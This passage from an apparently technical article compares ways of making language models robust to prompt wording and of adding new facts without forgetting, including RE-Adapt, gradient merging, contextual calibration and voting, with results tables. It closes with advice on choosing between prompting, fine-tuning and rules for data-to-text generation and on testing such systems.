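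| Model | News: chat model | News: direct fine-tuning | News: RE-Adapt | Unrelated: chat model | Unrelated: direct fine-tuning | Unrelated: RE-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 19 | 22 | 27 | 34 | 22 | 34 |
| Gemma 7B | 9 | 18 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | 21 | 22 | 22 | 13 | 23 |

RE-Adapt prevented the loss on unrelated questions in Llama and Mistral. Direct fine-tuning caused no such loss in Gemma, but Gemma's score still rose from 12 to 17 with RE-Adapt. RE-Adapt's advantage on the news questions is clear only for Llama. It isn't certain that separating the two kinds of training made the difference, because halving the strength of the changes may have helped by itself. Llama 3 answered unrelated questions better when Fleshman and Van Durme scaled down its instruction tuning, with no new training.

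The merged model takes no extra compute to run, but a developer needs the weights of both the pretrained and the chat version, which rules out most commercial models. The tests cover only question answering, so we don't know whether a merged model could still write a summary of a given length.

A developer can also train a model on its own outputs, which should cause less forgetting if Shenfeld and colleagues are right about distance. Reinforcement learning does this but needs a way to score the answers, whereas self-distillation needs only examples. The developer puts a reference answer in the prompt, has the model write its own version, and then trains it to write that version without the reference. Generating all the training data this way takes extra computing, and someone has to remove the wrong answers or the model will learn them. Müller and colleagues tried a simpler, related form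 of distillation, which lowered BLEU on medical text by only 0.4.

### Training for different phrasings

Sadrieh compared the main training methods for making a model less sensitive to wording. He trained four models on 48 datasets, each with several human-written prompt templates, and tested them on tasks that were not in the training data.

The simplest method is to train the model on every example in several phrasings, shuffled together. A consistency loss penalizes the model when its probabilities for the answer differ between phrasings of the same example. A contrastive loss makes the model's internal representations of those phrasings more similar, and its representations of different examples less similar.

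Gradient merging deals with phrasings that require opposite changes to the same weight. It first sets the smallest 20% of the values in each phrasing's gradient to zero. Then, for each weight, it finds the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. For example, if five phrasings require changes of +3, +2, +1, −1 and −2, the ordinary average is 0.6. The positive changes add up to 6 and the negative ones to 3, so merging averages only the positive ones, which gives 2.

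The table gives the average ROUGE-L score and the variance of an example's score across phrasings. The first row averages three runs, each with a different single phrasing.

| Training | Llama 1B, score | Llama 1B, variance | Qwen 0.6B, score | Qwen 0.6B, variance | Llama 8B, score | Llama 8B, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phrasing | 48.2 | 0.128 | 51.7 | 0.136 | 63.4 | 0.036 |
| Several phrasings, shuffled | 52.2 | 0.114 | 54.8 | 0.124 | 65.8 | 0.031 |
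| With consistency loss | 52.1 | 0.124 | 51.1 | 0.143 | 65.5 | 0.022 |
| With contrastive loss | 51.0 | 0.119 | 54.5 | 0.130 | 64.3 | 0.035 |
| With gradient merging | 50.0 | 0.067 | 54.1 | 0.056 | 64.3 | 0.026 |

Training on several phrasings in random order gave the best accuracy in three of the four models and was as simple as any other method. The training set grows with the number of phrasings. With about five per dataset here, training takes about five times as many steps. The first few phrasings bring most of the benefit. Qwen's score rose from 52.1 with one phrasing to 53.2 with two and 53.8 with three. Picking a good phrasing in advance did not work as well. When Sadrieh trained the small Llama only on the phrasings that had looked best in an earlier run, it scored 44.9, worse than with the first phrasing on the list.

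The variance nearly halved in the two small models, but the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the score, fell by only about a quarter in Llama and a third in Qwen. The gap in score between the best and worst phrasing for a whole dataset hardly changed. When Sadrieh scored the models by which permitted answer was most probable, the variance fell by only 8% and 2%.

A steadier model isn't necessarily more accurate, either. After merging, the small Llama gave the same answer under every phrasing for four of six questions on which it had been especially unstable, but at least one of those four answers was wrong. The variance in the table leaves out examples that the model gets wrong under every phrasing, so the result looks better when a question goes from unstable to always wrong.

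Merging needs more memory because it holds a gradient for each phrasing instead of just one. It also showed no clear advantage in the larger models, where Sadrieh trained only LoRA weights. This is a serious limitation, since few developers can afford to train all the weights of a large model.

The consistency loss had the lowest variance of any method in the larger Llama and the highest in the small Qwen. In the Llama models, it made answers more consistent on familiar tasks but not on new ones. For better answers on new tasks, several shuffled phrasings are the best first choice, and the more complicated methods have not yet improved results enough to justify the extra effort.

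### Reducing sensitivity without training

Most people who use a chat model can't retrain it. They can still correct for some of its biases when the answer comes from a fixed list. In contextual calibration, which Sadrieh describes in his review of earlier work, the user first replaces the input with something empty, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each answer. A fair prompt should favour none of them. A simple correction divides each answer's probability by the one it had for the empty input:

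$$P'(y\mid x)\propto\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid\text{N/A})}$$

Suppose a prompt gives "positive" a probability of 70% for the empty input and 60% for a real review. The review has made "positive" less likely, and the correction lowers the probability of "positive" to 39%. The correction needs one extra request, which the user has to repeat whenever the prompt changes. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, and it doesn't work for tasks like writing a weather report, where there is no fixed list of possible texts.

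Adding worked examples to the prompt is more widely useful. They show the model the length, format and style of the output, which a short instruction often doesn't specify. Eight examples closed most of the gap between the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 on school mathematics. But wording still matters when the prompt includes examples, as Sclar and colleagues found, and the separator between examples can also change the score. Examples also lengthen every request, which adds to the cost of a system that writes thousands of texts a day.

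A user can also ask the same question in several phrasings and take the most common answer. If each of five phrasings leads to the right answer 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time and the wrong answers are all the same, the majority is right 32% of the time, so voting lowers a weak model's accuracy. Real errors are rarely independent, because the same gap in what the model learned affects every phrasing.

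Voting doesn't work for long texts because two are almost never identical. The consensus method that Wang and colleagues used for translations would work, since it only needs a measure of similarity. It would favour a report that agrees with the others, but it wouldn't remove an error that most of them share. Using five phrasings takes five times as much computing as using one, and the sensitivity to phrasing returns as soon as the user goes back to one.

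### Prompting, fine-tuning or rules

Few projects have enough data to fine-tune a model. Most of those Reiter worked on had fewer than ten examples. Ten examples fit in a prompt, but a model fine-tuned on so few would become tied to their names and phrasing. For his kind of work, the realistic options are therefore prompting a general model or writing rules.

Reiter pointed out in his 2022 post on ChatGPT that very simple texts don't need a neural generator. A template such as "Wind: [speed] km/h from the [direction]" takes minutes to write and can't invent a wind speed. In August 2024, in the *building NLG systems* section of his blog, he was still warning that the newest technology isn't always the right one. Rules take effort, though, because the developer has to cover every case. If the developer forgets that the wind can be calm, the template will produce a nonsensical sentence, but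 it will be the same one every time and easy to fix.

Prompting makes more sense when the texts are long or the inputs vary too much for rules. The main risk is then inaccuracy, so someone has to check the facts. Code can do part of the checking by comparing names and numbers in the output with the input, or it can copy them into the text directly. Tidying the input also helps. In June 2024 Reiter reported that his student Barkavi Sundararajan had shown that language models describe data better when the input is well structured.

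Fine-tuning is worth considering when a project has thousands of accurate examples, a stable format and enough traffic to justify the work. It can improve a large model's output even on new material, as it did for the largest Qwen model in Song and colleagues' experiment, but it is more likely to make a small model brittle.

Fine-tuning is a poor way to supply facts, however. In the experiments with news questions, the unmodified Llama 3 chat model gave the exact answer 54% of the time when a search program put a relevant article in its prompt. The model that had learned the news through RE-Adapt did so 27% of the time without the article. Combining the two methods reached 59%. A developer with new facts should therefore start by putting them in the prompt, which is nearly always possible with weather data.

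A generator will change over time, whichever approach its developers choose. In May 2026 Reiter argued that complex prompts raise the same problems as conventional software, including testing and maintenance. A prompt that worked well with one model version can stop working well with the next, since the best phrasing often differs between models. Developers should keep the old version available until they have run the same tests on both.

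The test set should contain real inputs, including rare cases such as missing values and record temperatures. It should also contain copies of ordinary inputs with the facts reordered, the numbers changed or a full stop removed, because these edits were enough to lower the scores of fine-tuned models. Rewording the prompt a few times will show how much the results depend on its exact phrasing, and repeating the same prompt a few times will show how much they vary by chance.

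Testers should count factual errors and omissions instead of relying on BLEU or ROUGE, and compare the outputs from before and after an update text by text. If an update corrects 12 of 200 reports and spoils 10 others, the share of correct reports rises by only one percentage point, and the ten new errors may be more dangerous than the old ones. A small test can also miss serious errors entirely. If 3% of reports contain one, a test of 100 reports will find none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so a system that produces thousands of forecasts needs a larger test or continued checks after its release.
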